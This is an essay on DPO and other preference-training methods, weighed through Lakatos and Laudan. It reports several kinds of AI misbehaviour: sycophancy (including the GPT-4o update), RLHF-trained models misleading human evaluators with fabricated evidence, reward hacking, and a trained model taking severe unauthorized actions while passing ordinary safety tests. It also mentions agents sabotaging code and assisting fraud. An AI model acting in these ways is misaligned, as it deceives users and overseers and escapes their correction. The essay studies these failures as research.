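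The theory also implies, more troublingly for anyone comparing methods, that two DPO runs can have nearly the same loss but produce different policies. DPO's loss depends only on β times h, so if a developer doubles β and halves the learning rate, the loss can follow nearly the same curve while h ends up about half as large. In one such pair of runs, the validation losses were almost identical, but one policy's KL divergence from the reference model was about three times the other's, and their AlpacaEval 2 scores differed by about 14 points. On the same benchmark, the four tuned pairwise methods tested by Gorbatovski and colleagues were within 1.5 points of one another, though the numbers are not directly comparable because that study used different models and a different judge.

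Choosing settings by the loss is therefore risky. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) finds the same problem even when β stays fixed. Across five sizes of Qwen3 model, the correlation between runs' rankings by validation loss and by benchmark results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67.

Most of the variants that Kruzhilov examined share DPO's factor of β, but IPO does not. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the slope of IPO's loss has a magnitude of 10, compared with 0.05 for DPO. With plain gradient descent, an experiment that used the same β and learning rate for both methods would mostly compare large steps with small ones. AdamW, the commonly used optimizer, rescales the steps and hides much of this effect unless β is very small.

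Kruzhilov proposes dividing DPO's loss by β and subtracting a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged and lets developers set β and the learning rate separately. Unlike most papers on DPO variants, the paper does not claim that its new loss trains better models than well-tuned DPO.

### Repairs to earlier repairs

Lakatos faulted Carnap's followers for working on problems that their own programme had created. Some DPO variants avoid this criticism because they address problems that RLHF had before DPO existed. R-DPO addresses the drift toward longer answers, cDPO addresses wrong labels, and KTO addresses the shortage of paired comparisons. IPO is a mixed case, because the overfitting it addresses affects RLHF too, though probably less than it affects DPO.

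DPOP and Cal-DPO fit the criticism better. Both try to control each answer's absolute probability, which DPO's loss leaves free, as the cases of likelihood displacement showed. Cal-DPO sets a target for each answer, which makes it a pointwise method, the type that did worse in the larger tuned models. SimPO's trouble with answer length is another self-made problem. DPOP at least came with the prediction that pairs with nearly the same wording would do the most damage, but the tests by Razin and colleagues did not support it.

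Li compares this episode to an earlier one in image generation. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GAN losses on four image datasets, using the same architecture and tuning each loss separately. Most reached similar scores with enough tuning, and none consistently beat a loss from the original GAN paper. The paper concluded that reported improvements might come more from computing budgets and tuning than from better algorithms. By 2018, researchers had proposed what *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) calls "a plethora" of losses and other modifications.

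The parallel is good, although the tuned study by Gorbatovski and colleagues supports it better than Li's. In both fields, researchers kept adjusting the loss because changes to it are easy to make and publish, and most of the reported gains shrank under fair comparison. As a series of attempts to beat DPO, the variants look degenerating. IPO is a partial exception, because other researchers' experiments confirmed its prediction about drift.

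I think comparing the variants taught researchers something, but the credit belongs to those who made the comparisons rather than to the variants' developers. Separating the effect of the score from the effect of pairwise ranking required methods that differed in each respect, and Kruzhilov's analysis explains why so many earlier comparisons were unreliable. The ORPO, Cal-DPO and SimPO papers did not predict that pairwise losses would do better or that β would act as a step size. Other researchers found this by holding the data, models and tuning fixed, and they could have learned much the same from a few deliberately chosen losses.

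## Have the known failures been solved, and do rival approaches do better?

Researchers have linked preference optimization to four faults: padded answers, agreement with users' mistakes, a loss of variety, and wrong answers that convince the people checking them. Lakatos's test depends on who predicted each fault and whether fixing it led to any results beyond the fix. It also requires comparing the programme with its rivals, since a programme with many faults may still be the best one available.

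### Longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues noticed the drift toward longer outputs in 2020 and found that it explained part of their summarizer's advantage. Later papers kept reporting the drift, but *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) says most of them dismissed it as a side effect of PPO.

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-generated preferences. To separate length from quality, they compared answers of similar length before and after RLHF. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they held length constant, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

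They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so a 100-token answer scores 0.64 and any 156-token answer scores 1, even if it is nonsense. The table shows how often simulated judges preferred each method's answers to the supervised model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
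| RLHF with a learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the supervised model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The judges' preference for length can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers were longer than the formula-trained model's answers but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to make its answers more descriptive to make them longer.

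The WebGPT labels had a fairly weak bias toward length, since always picking the longer answer would match 56% of them. Yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so training had greatly amplified the bias. No remedy worked on all three datasets. Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones worked well on Stack, where judges preferred the resulting short answers to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. But on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed.

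A more general repair is to combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022 that this had not helped them, and suspected that their reward models were too alike because all came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by pretraining five models that differed only in their random seed. Combinations of reward models with different pretraining resisted overoptimization better than combinations with the same pretraining. This is a modest prediction, but it was public before another group confirmed it. The repair was still limited, because the reward models shared some errors. In one example, all of them gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

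By 2026 developers could use training losses that correct for length, and benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 adjusted their scores for it. But model judges still tend to rate longer answers higher, so the source of the length bias remains.

### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

Ethan Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in language models in 2022. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues later found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful the answers are. This finding suggested a cause of sycophancy but did not show when training would increase it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used the formula for RLHF's optimal policy to work out when it does.

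Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree, and m₀ the same average over answers that correct the user. After training,

chance of agreeing = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

The chance rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If p is 30% and agreeing answers score 1 while corrections score 0, the chance rises to 54% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 0.5.

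Average reward can be a poor guide to the effects of strong optimization. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.4. Light training (β = 10) lowers the chance of agreement from 30% to 29%, but heavy training (β = 1) raises that chance to 50%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare high scores. Checking a lightly trained model would therefore mislead a developer about a heavily trained one.

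To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The theory predicts that best-of-n sampling will increase agreement on those questions and reduce it on the others, and it did. The predicted reduction is less obvious, since most earlier work had described only an increase. Still, the test was not very severe, because if a reward model scores agreeing replies higher, picking the highest-scoring reply will usually produce agreement.

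The theory also gives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the first example, this correction is 1 point and keeps the chance of agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman had already shown by experiment in 2024 that penalizing agreement reduces sycophancy in best-of-n sampling, so the theory explains a known fix. Any such penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

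### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

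*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward puts corrections 1 point ahead of agreement, while users' ratings put agreement 3 points ahead. If the ratings get 20% of the weight, corrections still lead by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 30%, agreement leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published the real weights. A developer who raised the weight on ratings in small steps would see corrections stay ahead until one small step put agreement ahead.

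The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. The company launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch.

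A Lakatosian would count this as a known anomaly. Researchers had known for more than two years that people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and a developer who took that finding seriously would have tested for it. The promised changes are sensible, but they affect how OpenAI checks its models and imply nothing new about how training works.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from people who asked the questions should produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent raters, because people who ask a question often believe the mistake it contains. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so the incident fits the conjecture. It can't confirm the conjecture, because it happened earlier and involved several changes at once. A proper test would have prompt writers and an independent group label the same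 answers, then compare the reward models trained on each group's labels.

### Loss of variety

Models also repeat themselves. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives the example of character names, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma. It cites research that found supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO, the preference stage, then reduced it. After preference training, a model's answers all meant the same thing on 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. A single answer may be right for a factual question, but the lack of variety is a loss when people ask for stories or ideas.

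Much of this follows from the standard objective. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model finds both equally likely. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 1, the best policy produces A 80% of the time, which matches people's preferences. At β = 0.1, the odds of A over B become 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, and the minority's answer practically disappears.

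*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this result and attributes it to the KL penalty. One part of the penalty favors spreading probability over many answers, and the other favors answers that the reference model would write. Because β controls both, lowering it to loosen the tie to the reference model also reduces variety. The paper's remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight. In the example, setting the weight on spread to 1 would keep A at 80% however weak the tie to the reference model became.

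This explanation also implies that a model with less varied answers will gain less from repeated attempts at a problem. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and makes ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. If all ten attempts are the same, the figure stays at 10%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports that lost variety does reduce models' ability to solve hard problems in several attempts. The prediction and the test appeared together, but the paper connects bland stories with failures on difficult problems, which a developer might otherwise have treated separately.

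Another explanation is that the labels cause the collapse. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones. A perfect reward model would then reproduce their preference for conventional answers, and collecting more labels would not remove it. Separate weights would help a policy match people's preferences but would not broaden preferences that are already too narrow. The paper also shows that collapse is not inevitable. Some models give more varied answers than the people they imitate, and supervised fine-tuning can move models toward the right level of variety whether they start with too much or too little.

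Developers can easily miss mode collapse because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, the usual tests grade one answer at a time, and each answer may be good. The problem was still open in 2026, and researchers were proposing new remedies, as in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026).

### Wrong answers that persuade

In 2019 Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, warned that such training might lead people to believe they controlled AI when they did not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to fool the people who check them.

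The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs, which the researchers checked with an average of 34 tests each. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the models' work, gave them three minutes per question or ten per program, and paid them more for correct judgments.

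For the questions, they trained one policy with a reward model built for this task and another with a general reward model, fitted to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. Training barely improved the models' accuracy but strongly affected the evaluators.

| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
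|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance.

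In the programming result, the reward came from automated tests rather than human comparisons. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, a rule the researchers chose because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple ones. This stand-in agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. The row therefore shows what happens when a model trains against a hurried check, whether a person or a program performs it. The models were also small, and evaluators with more time might have done better.

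Of the predictions about these four faults, this one has the best record. One of the programme's founders made it publicly five years before another group confirmed it with human judges. But this success counts against the programme's core assumption that people can judge outputs more easily than produce them. The programme's heuristic suggests giving human judges AI assistants that look for errors to remedy this. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such assistants had not tested them on misleading errors like these.

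### What automated researchers repaired

The strongest recent evidence that developers can repair known faults comes from an experiment with AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and power seeking. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. It could not copy answers from a stronger model.

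For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods also beat the ideas that 28 experienced safety researchers proposed for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the safety researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150.

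The repairs lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost ability allowed these drops because its samples were too small to reliably detect any drop below about 11 to 13 points. The experiments also don't show whether the repairs would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

For power seeking, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference optimization, mostly DPO. The agents also switched to it for jailbreaks and for models that hide their uncertainty, once it scored better than supervised fine-tuning. For sycophancy, though, 98% of proposals had the model imitate its own non-sycophantic answers. The best methods for deception from both the agents and the human researchers also relied on imitation. In their proposal, the human researchers explicitly rejected preference losses and cited the experiment by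 Razin and colleagues in which DPO made a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Preference optimization is therefore still useful for some failures, but the agents preferred imitation for sycophancy, one of the faults most closely associated with preference optimization.

Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that nobody could change after the results came in. This guards against explanations invented afterward, although the agents predicted little beyond an improvement. Of the four faults above, the study covers only sycophancy. The agents need a benchmark to work toward, and an ordinary benchmark that relied on misled evaluators would reward the behavior it was supposed to detect.

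A further experiment suggests the approach may work on larger models. Training data designed by Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% in an automated audit. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

### Would the safeguards fail together?

Developers usually combine several safeguards in case one fails. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail in the same cases, ten protect no better than one. Dung and Mai (2026) use this example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to explain why they compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail.

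They judge RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behavior.
- Later training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

On this analysis, AI feedback, which replaces human judges with models, has all five of RLHF's weaknesses and is also vulnerable to collusion between the model and its judge. Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model's labels train a stronger one, has all six weaknesses. Techniques that depend less on feedback, such as editing a model's internal representations, share fewer of RLHF's weaknesses.

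Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. It is also inconsistent in places. In their summary table, they list iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The conditions concern catastrophic risks, so the analysis has little bearing on padded answers or repeated names. But Wen and colleagues tested its fourth condition in an experiment, and found that training made the problem worse when evaluators could not judge the answers well.

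### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards has arguably produced something new. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it trained on checkable problems without demonstrations, had learned to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps. Nothing in preference optimization implied this. But DeepSeek found the behavior by running the training, so it was more a discovery than a prediction.

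The approach predicts that models will mislead evaluators less, because a model rewarded for the correct answer gains nothing by persuading anyone of a wrong one. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a reward that imitated human judgment. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The same reasoning applies to sycophancy on factual questions, since a correct check never rewards agreement with a mistake. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward did favor agreement, the fault would lie in how the check was written.

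Writing a good check is hard. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the answer and favored refusals. According to a larger model used as a judge, the smallest policy, with 2 billion parameters, exploited this reward in 42.6% of its answers. At 32 billion parameters the rate fell to 18.3%, but 54.9% of the answers were worse than before the reinforcement learning. Adding a comparison with reference answers to the reward lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's figures to 11.9% and 26.4%. Larger models and a better reward thus reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it. The first reward was deliberately crude, so these results don't show how often a careful check fails.

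The consequences can go well beyond bad answers. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model with reinforcement learning on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat, and it learned to do so. In later simulations, the model took severe, unauthorized actions to get a high score, which the version from before this training never did. Yet it appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy, so ordinary safety tests would have missed much of the problem. The study largely confirms researchers' long-standing worry that cheating in training might spread in this way.

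Qi and colleagues consider this model a plausible stand-in for what Anthropic's training might produce if the company did not try to prevent and detect reward hacking. Even with those efforts, Anthropic's ordinary models have had problems. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment, and said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Checkable rewards therefore remove deception aimed at human judges but leave room for deception aimed at the grader.

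Their effect on variety is less clear. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor, so a correct solution that was rare relative to the others stays rare. In practice the policy may narrow further. The reading list of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) includes a paper whose title describes KL-regularized reinforcement learning as "designed to mode collapse".

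### Rules that a model reasons about

A different approach gives the model written rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI introduced a version called deliberative alignment in December 2024. During reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the rules scores the answers. OpenAI reported that the trained models resisted more jailbreaks while refusing fewer harmless requests. Both results matter because a model could resist more jailbreaks just by refusing more of everything. The idea is that a model that knows the rules will handle unfamiliar cases better, which is also the theory behind Anthropic's 2026 constitution.

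This approach is less of a rival than it seems, because a judge model scores answers against written principles, much as in Constitutional AI. It therefore has the same weakness as AI feedback if the judge favors long answers or can't recognize wrong ones. The new part is that the policy itself learns to apply the rules.

Written rules have little effect if training rewards the behaviour they discourage. In April 2025, OpenAI's published Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the GPT-4o update was sycophantic anyway. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These cases don't test deliberative alignment specifically, but they show that current training as a whole has not solved the problem.

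The table compares the two approaches on each fault. The entries on misled evaluators and on reward hacking under checkable rewards are based on experiments, while most of the others are inferred from how the methods work.

| Fault | Checkable rewards | Reasoning about written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Padded answers | Remove the incentive to impress a judge, but don't favor brevity | Share the fault if the judge likes length |
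| Sycophancy | Remove the incentive on factual questions, but don't address matters of opinion | Address it if the reward enforces the rules |
| Loss of variety | Probably share it | Don't address it |
| Misled evaluators | Mostly remove it where a check is reliable | Share it if the judge can be fooled |
| Reward hacking | Share it, sometimes with severe results | Share it to the extent that the judge makes mistakes |

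Neither approach has fully replaced preference training. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that its reinforcement learning combined many reward signals, covering whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The reward thus drew on all three approaches, and the trouble with GPT-4o came from how they were balanced. Checkable rewards have since taken over much of the work in mathematics and programming, as the DeepSeek-V4 recipe shows. But they can't yet handle the rest, because no program can check which of two condolence letters is kinder. The DeepSeek-V4 recipe uses a judge for tasks like that.

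## Is it overreach to describe cheaper training methods in these terms?

Developers mostly choose a training method based on its cost and the quality of the resulting model. A skeptic could accept every experimental result so far and still object to calling DPO, or any other method, part of a progressive or degenerating research programme. On this view, DPO is an engineering improvement, and we should judge it by its savings and test scores rather than by Lakatos's criteria.

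### The skeptic's case

A training method can't be true or false. Nightingale (2014), in *What is Technology?*, explains why using the philosopher John Searle's idea of the direction of fit between minds and the world. Someone who believes it is raining when the sun is out has to change the belief, while someone who wants a cold drink has to change the world by getting one. Scientific theories are like beliefs, because scientists revise them when they don't match the evidence. Designs are like desires, because engineers adjust a machine until it does what the design requires. The machine may work or malfunction, but only statements can be true or false. DPO's loss is a design for changing a model, so it makes little sense to ask whether experiments have confirmed it.

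Another argument is that a cheaper way to reach RLHF's result is not a new theory in the series. Lakatos gave credit for new predictions, and under ideal conditions DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. A laboratory that switched from RLHF to DPO would then get the same model for less money, and nobody could tell from the model's answers which method had produced it. Logarithm tables likewise shortened astronomers' calculations without adding any predictions to their theories.

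The terms come from the study of nature. Lakatos's examples of a hard core include Newton's laws, Niels Bohr's postulates about how atoms emit light, and Prout's conjecture about atomic weights. Chall (2019), in *Model-Groups as Scientific Research Programmes*, observes that Lakatos never said clearly what a core consists of, but that all his cores include commitments about what exists. A loss function does not include any commitments of this kind.

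Engineers also work to different standards. Hronszky's *Technological "Paradigms"* reviews attempts to apply the ideas of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn to technology. In 1962 Kuhn described scientists as solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, until its failures provoke a crisis. Hronszky says technologists differ from Kuhn's scientists in several ways. Technologists count costs, settle for a solution that is good enough, and have to deliver something that works. When they lack the right tools, they can't narrow the question as easily as scientists can. Their projects may also fail for lack of time, which does not show that the approach was wrong.

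The skeptic's last complaint is about inflated language. After Kuhn's book appeared, people announced paradigms in sociology, economics, literature and the arts, which astonished Kuhn. According to Hronszky, the philosopher Gary Gutting judged in 1980 that most of these borrowings had produced only trivial analogies. SimPO adds a target margin to a loss and averages over tokens. Calling this a development in a paradigm would make it sound more important without explaining anything about it.

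### Paradigms made for technology

Historians and economists who borrowed Kuhn's idea changed it to suit technology. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant treated a technological paradigm as the accepted way of doing a technical job, shared by a community of practitioners. He also added the "presumptive anomaly", which Kuhn's account lacks. It arises when a scientific theory implies that a technology that still works will fail under more demanding conditions, and engineers sometimes abandon the technology for that reason. In Constant's main case, aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound, while propeller aircraft were still improving.

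The criticism of DPO that led to IPO is similar. In 2023, when developers were only beginning to use DPO, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worked out from its equations that it would have trouble with near-unanimous preferences. This was a real prediction, and later experiments partly confirmed it. A concept designed for technology therefore describes this episode well.

Economists developed more modest concepts. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, used Kuhn's term "paradigm" to explain the direction of technical change. According to the STEPS Centre's summary, Dosi's paradigms are clusters of possible solutions to a technical problem, and economic and institutional forces influence which of them people adopt. Dosi admitted that the parallel between science and technology might be tenuous.

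Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter similarly described periods in which engineers improve one guiding model, such as the DC-3 airliner. Hronszky contrasts the aircraft makers, who produced variations on one concrete design, with the physicists who developed mechanics by carrying the same principles into new fields. Most DPO variants also look like variations on one design. This description fits the null results on variants without implying that any of them failed as a theory.

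In 1981 the historian Rachel Laudan organized a conference on technological change that led to a 1984 volume subtitled *Are Models of Scientific Change Relevant?* According to Hronszky, she held that the anomalies that drive technical change can come from anywhere. Hronszky agrees because new social values, such as concern for the environment, can change what counts as a properly functioning technology. A training method that produces excellent models could then have an anomaly simply because it uses too much computing power. On this account, the computing power a method needs is part of the technology's internal history, and DPO fixed a real fault in RLHF, though fixing it was not necessarily a discovery.

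### The claims that come with a method

The skeptic is right that a loss function has no truth value, but papers about training methods contain much more than loss functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* distinguishes technical norms, such as "If you want X, you should do Y", from statements of natural or causal necessity, such as "If X is to be achieved, Y needs to be done". Philosophers disagree about whether the norms can be true, but the statements of necessity can be true or false in the ordinary way.

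Advice about training depends on claims about cause and effect. For example, "Remove very similar pairs before using DPO" is good advice only if training on such pairs makes the preferred answers less likely, which is the claim that Razin and colleagues tested.

The philosopher Mario Bunge classed such claims in technology as "operative" theories, which concern action itself and arise in applied research rather than coming from science. Engineers still develop them scientifically, using idealized models and revising them as predictions succeed or fail. Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n sampling is a good example, since it correctly predicted results beyond the data they had fitted.

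Some claims of this kind are worth little. "DPO matches PPO" is testable only if someone specifies the model, the data and how much tuning each method receives. "Our loss scores higher than DPO" is also testable, but tuned comparisons have provided little support for it. When such a claim fails, we learn little else, because few of the variants came with an idea that had other implications.

Engineers have a practical reason to care whether a result was a prediction or a fit. A developer who reads that a new loss gained two points on someone else's model wants to know whether it will do the same on the next model. Lakatos's demand for novel facts helps answer that question, whether or not anyone calls the method a theory.

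The argument from cost also has a weak premise, because in practice DPO and RLHF produce different models. An astronomer whose tables gave a different position for Mars than a full calculation would conclude that the tables were wrong, but when DPO and PPO produce different models, someone has to test which is better. The claim that DPO gives the same quality for less money is therefore empirical, and the evidence supports the lower cost better than the equal quality. The skeptic can fairly answer that researchers learned most of what they know about these differences by studying DPO, and that its inventors had not predicted them.

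### Is a smaller bill a solved problem?

The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a measure of progress that seems better suited to engineering. Science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones. He introduced this measure in *Progress and Its Problems* and defended it against his critics in *The Philosophy of Progress* (Laudan, 1981). A theory solves a problem if, together with the starting conditions, it implies a description of the situation that needed explaining. The theory doesn't have to be true. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the center and still solved the problem of why planets sometimes appear to move backward.

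Laudan thought it easier to compare theories by the problems they solve than by their content. Any theory has infinitely many consequences, so we can say it has more content than a rival only if it implies everything the rival does, which almost never happens. The problems a theory has solved are finite, and people can list them. Laudan also didn't require a new theory to keep all the successes of the old one. DPO removed the separate reward model, which developers could inspect and reuse, but that loss would not disqualify it if it solved enough problems that RLHF had left open.

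Solving conceptual problems also counts as progress. Popper held that science progresses only when empirical content grows, but Laudan gave a central role to removing confusions and conflicts between ideas. DPO made some progress of this kind, because the 2023 proof showed that learning from comparisons does not, in principle, need a separate reward model.

*In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, by Noretta Koertge, one of the critics Laudan was answering, summarizes his scoring system. Theories gain marks for the empirical problems they solve and lose marks for the anomalies and conceptual problems they create. DPO would gain marks for training without a reward model or fresh samples. It would lose some for likelihood displacement and for a penalty that can fail when preferences look unanimous. The total depends on how much each item matters, and Laudan conceded that his account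 still lacked clear rules for counting problems and weighing their importance.

Cost does not fit easily into this system. Laudan separated cognitive goals, such as understanding, reliable knowledge and conceptual simplicity, from non-cognitive ones, such as a large salary or the respect of one's peers. A lower computing bill looks like a non-cognitive goal, and Laudan thought it irrational to accept a belief because doing so serves a goal of that kind. A laboratory can use DPO because it is cheap without making this mistake, since using a tool is not the same as believing something. But it would make the mistake if it concluded that DPO is as good as PPO because it could not afford to try PPO.

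Savings can still serve a cognitive goal if researchers spend them on better experiments. If one method costs a quarter as much per training run as another, a researcher can do 20 runs for the price of five, which halves the standard error of the average score. Five runs per method were too few to settle whether ORPO's four-point lead over DPO in Li's study was real. Laudan's measure counts the reliable knowledge that the savings fund, but not the savings themselves.

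Chall has already combined Laudan with Lakatos to assess unfinished research. After physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, many kept working on alternatives to the standard account of how particles acquire mass, although no experiment supported them. Chall treats each family of alternatives as a "model-group" with a shared core. When experiments rule out individual models, physicists use the core to build new ones. She argues that Lakatos's verdicts require hindsight, so she uses Laudan's measure to judge which groups are worth pursuing now.

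The DPO variants have a similar structure, with a common idea and many disposable versions. Chall also shows that one can apply Lakatos to things that are not yet theories. But her models describe particles and could one day become theories, whereas nobody expects ORPO to become one. Laudan's distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it applies more easily, because a developer can reasonably try a new loss without believing that it is better.

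### "Improvement" needs a standard too

A skeptic could drop the philosophy and ask whether DPO is an improvement. This is easy to answer if DPO costs less than PPO and equals it in every other respect. If each method is better on some criteria, the answer depends on how one combines the criteria, and Maarten Franssen argues in *Design research programs* that this is a deep problem. He was criticizing the philosopher Theo Kuipers's account, in which a design either has a desired property or lacks it. Most properties that matter in design come in degrees, so each criterion produces its own ranking of the options.

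The rankings below are invented, but they show what can go wrong. Best-of-n sampling needs less training but takes more compute every time someone uses the model.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers | PPO | DPO | Best-of-n |
| Total cost | DPO | Best-of-n | PPO |
| Ease of changing the goal later | Best-of-n | PPO | DPO |

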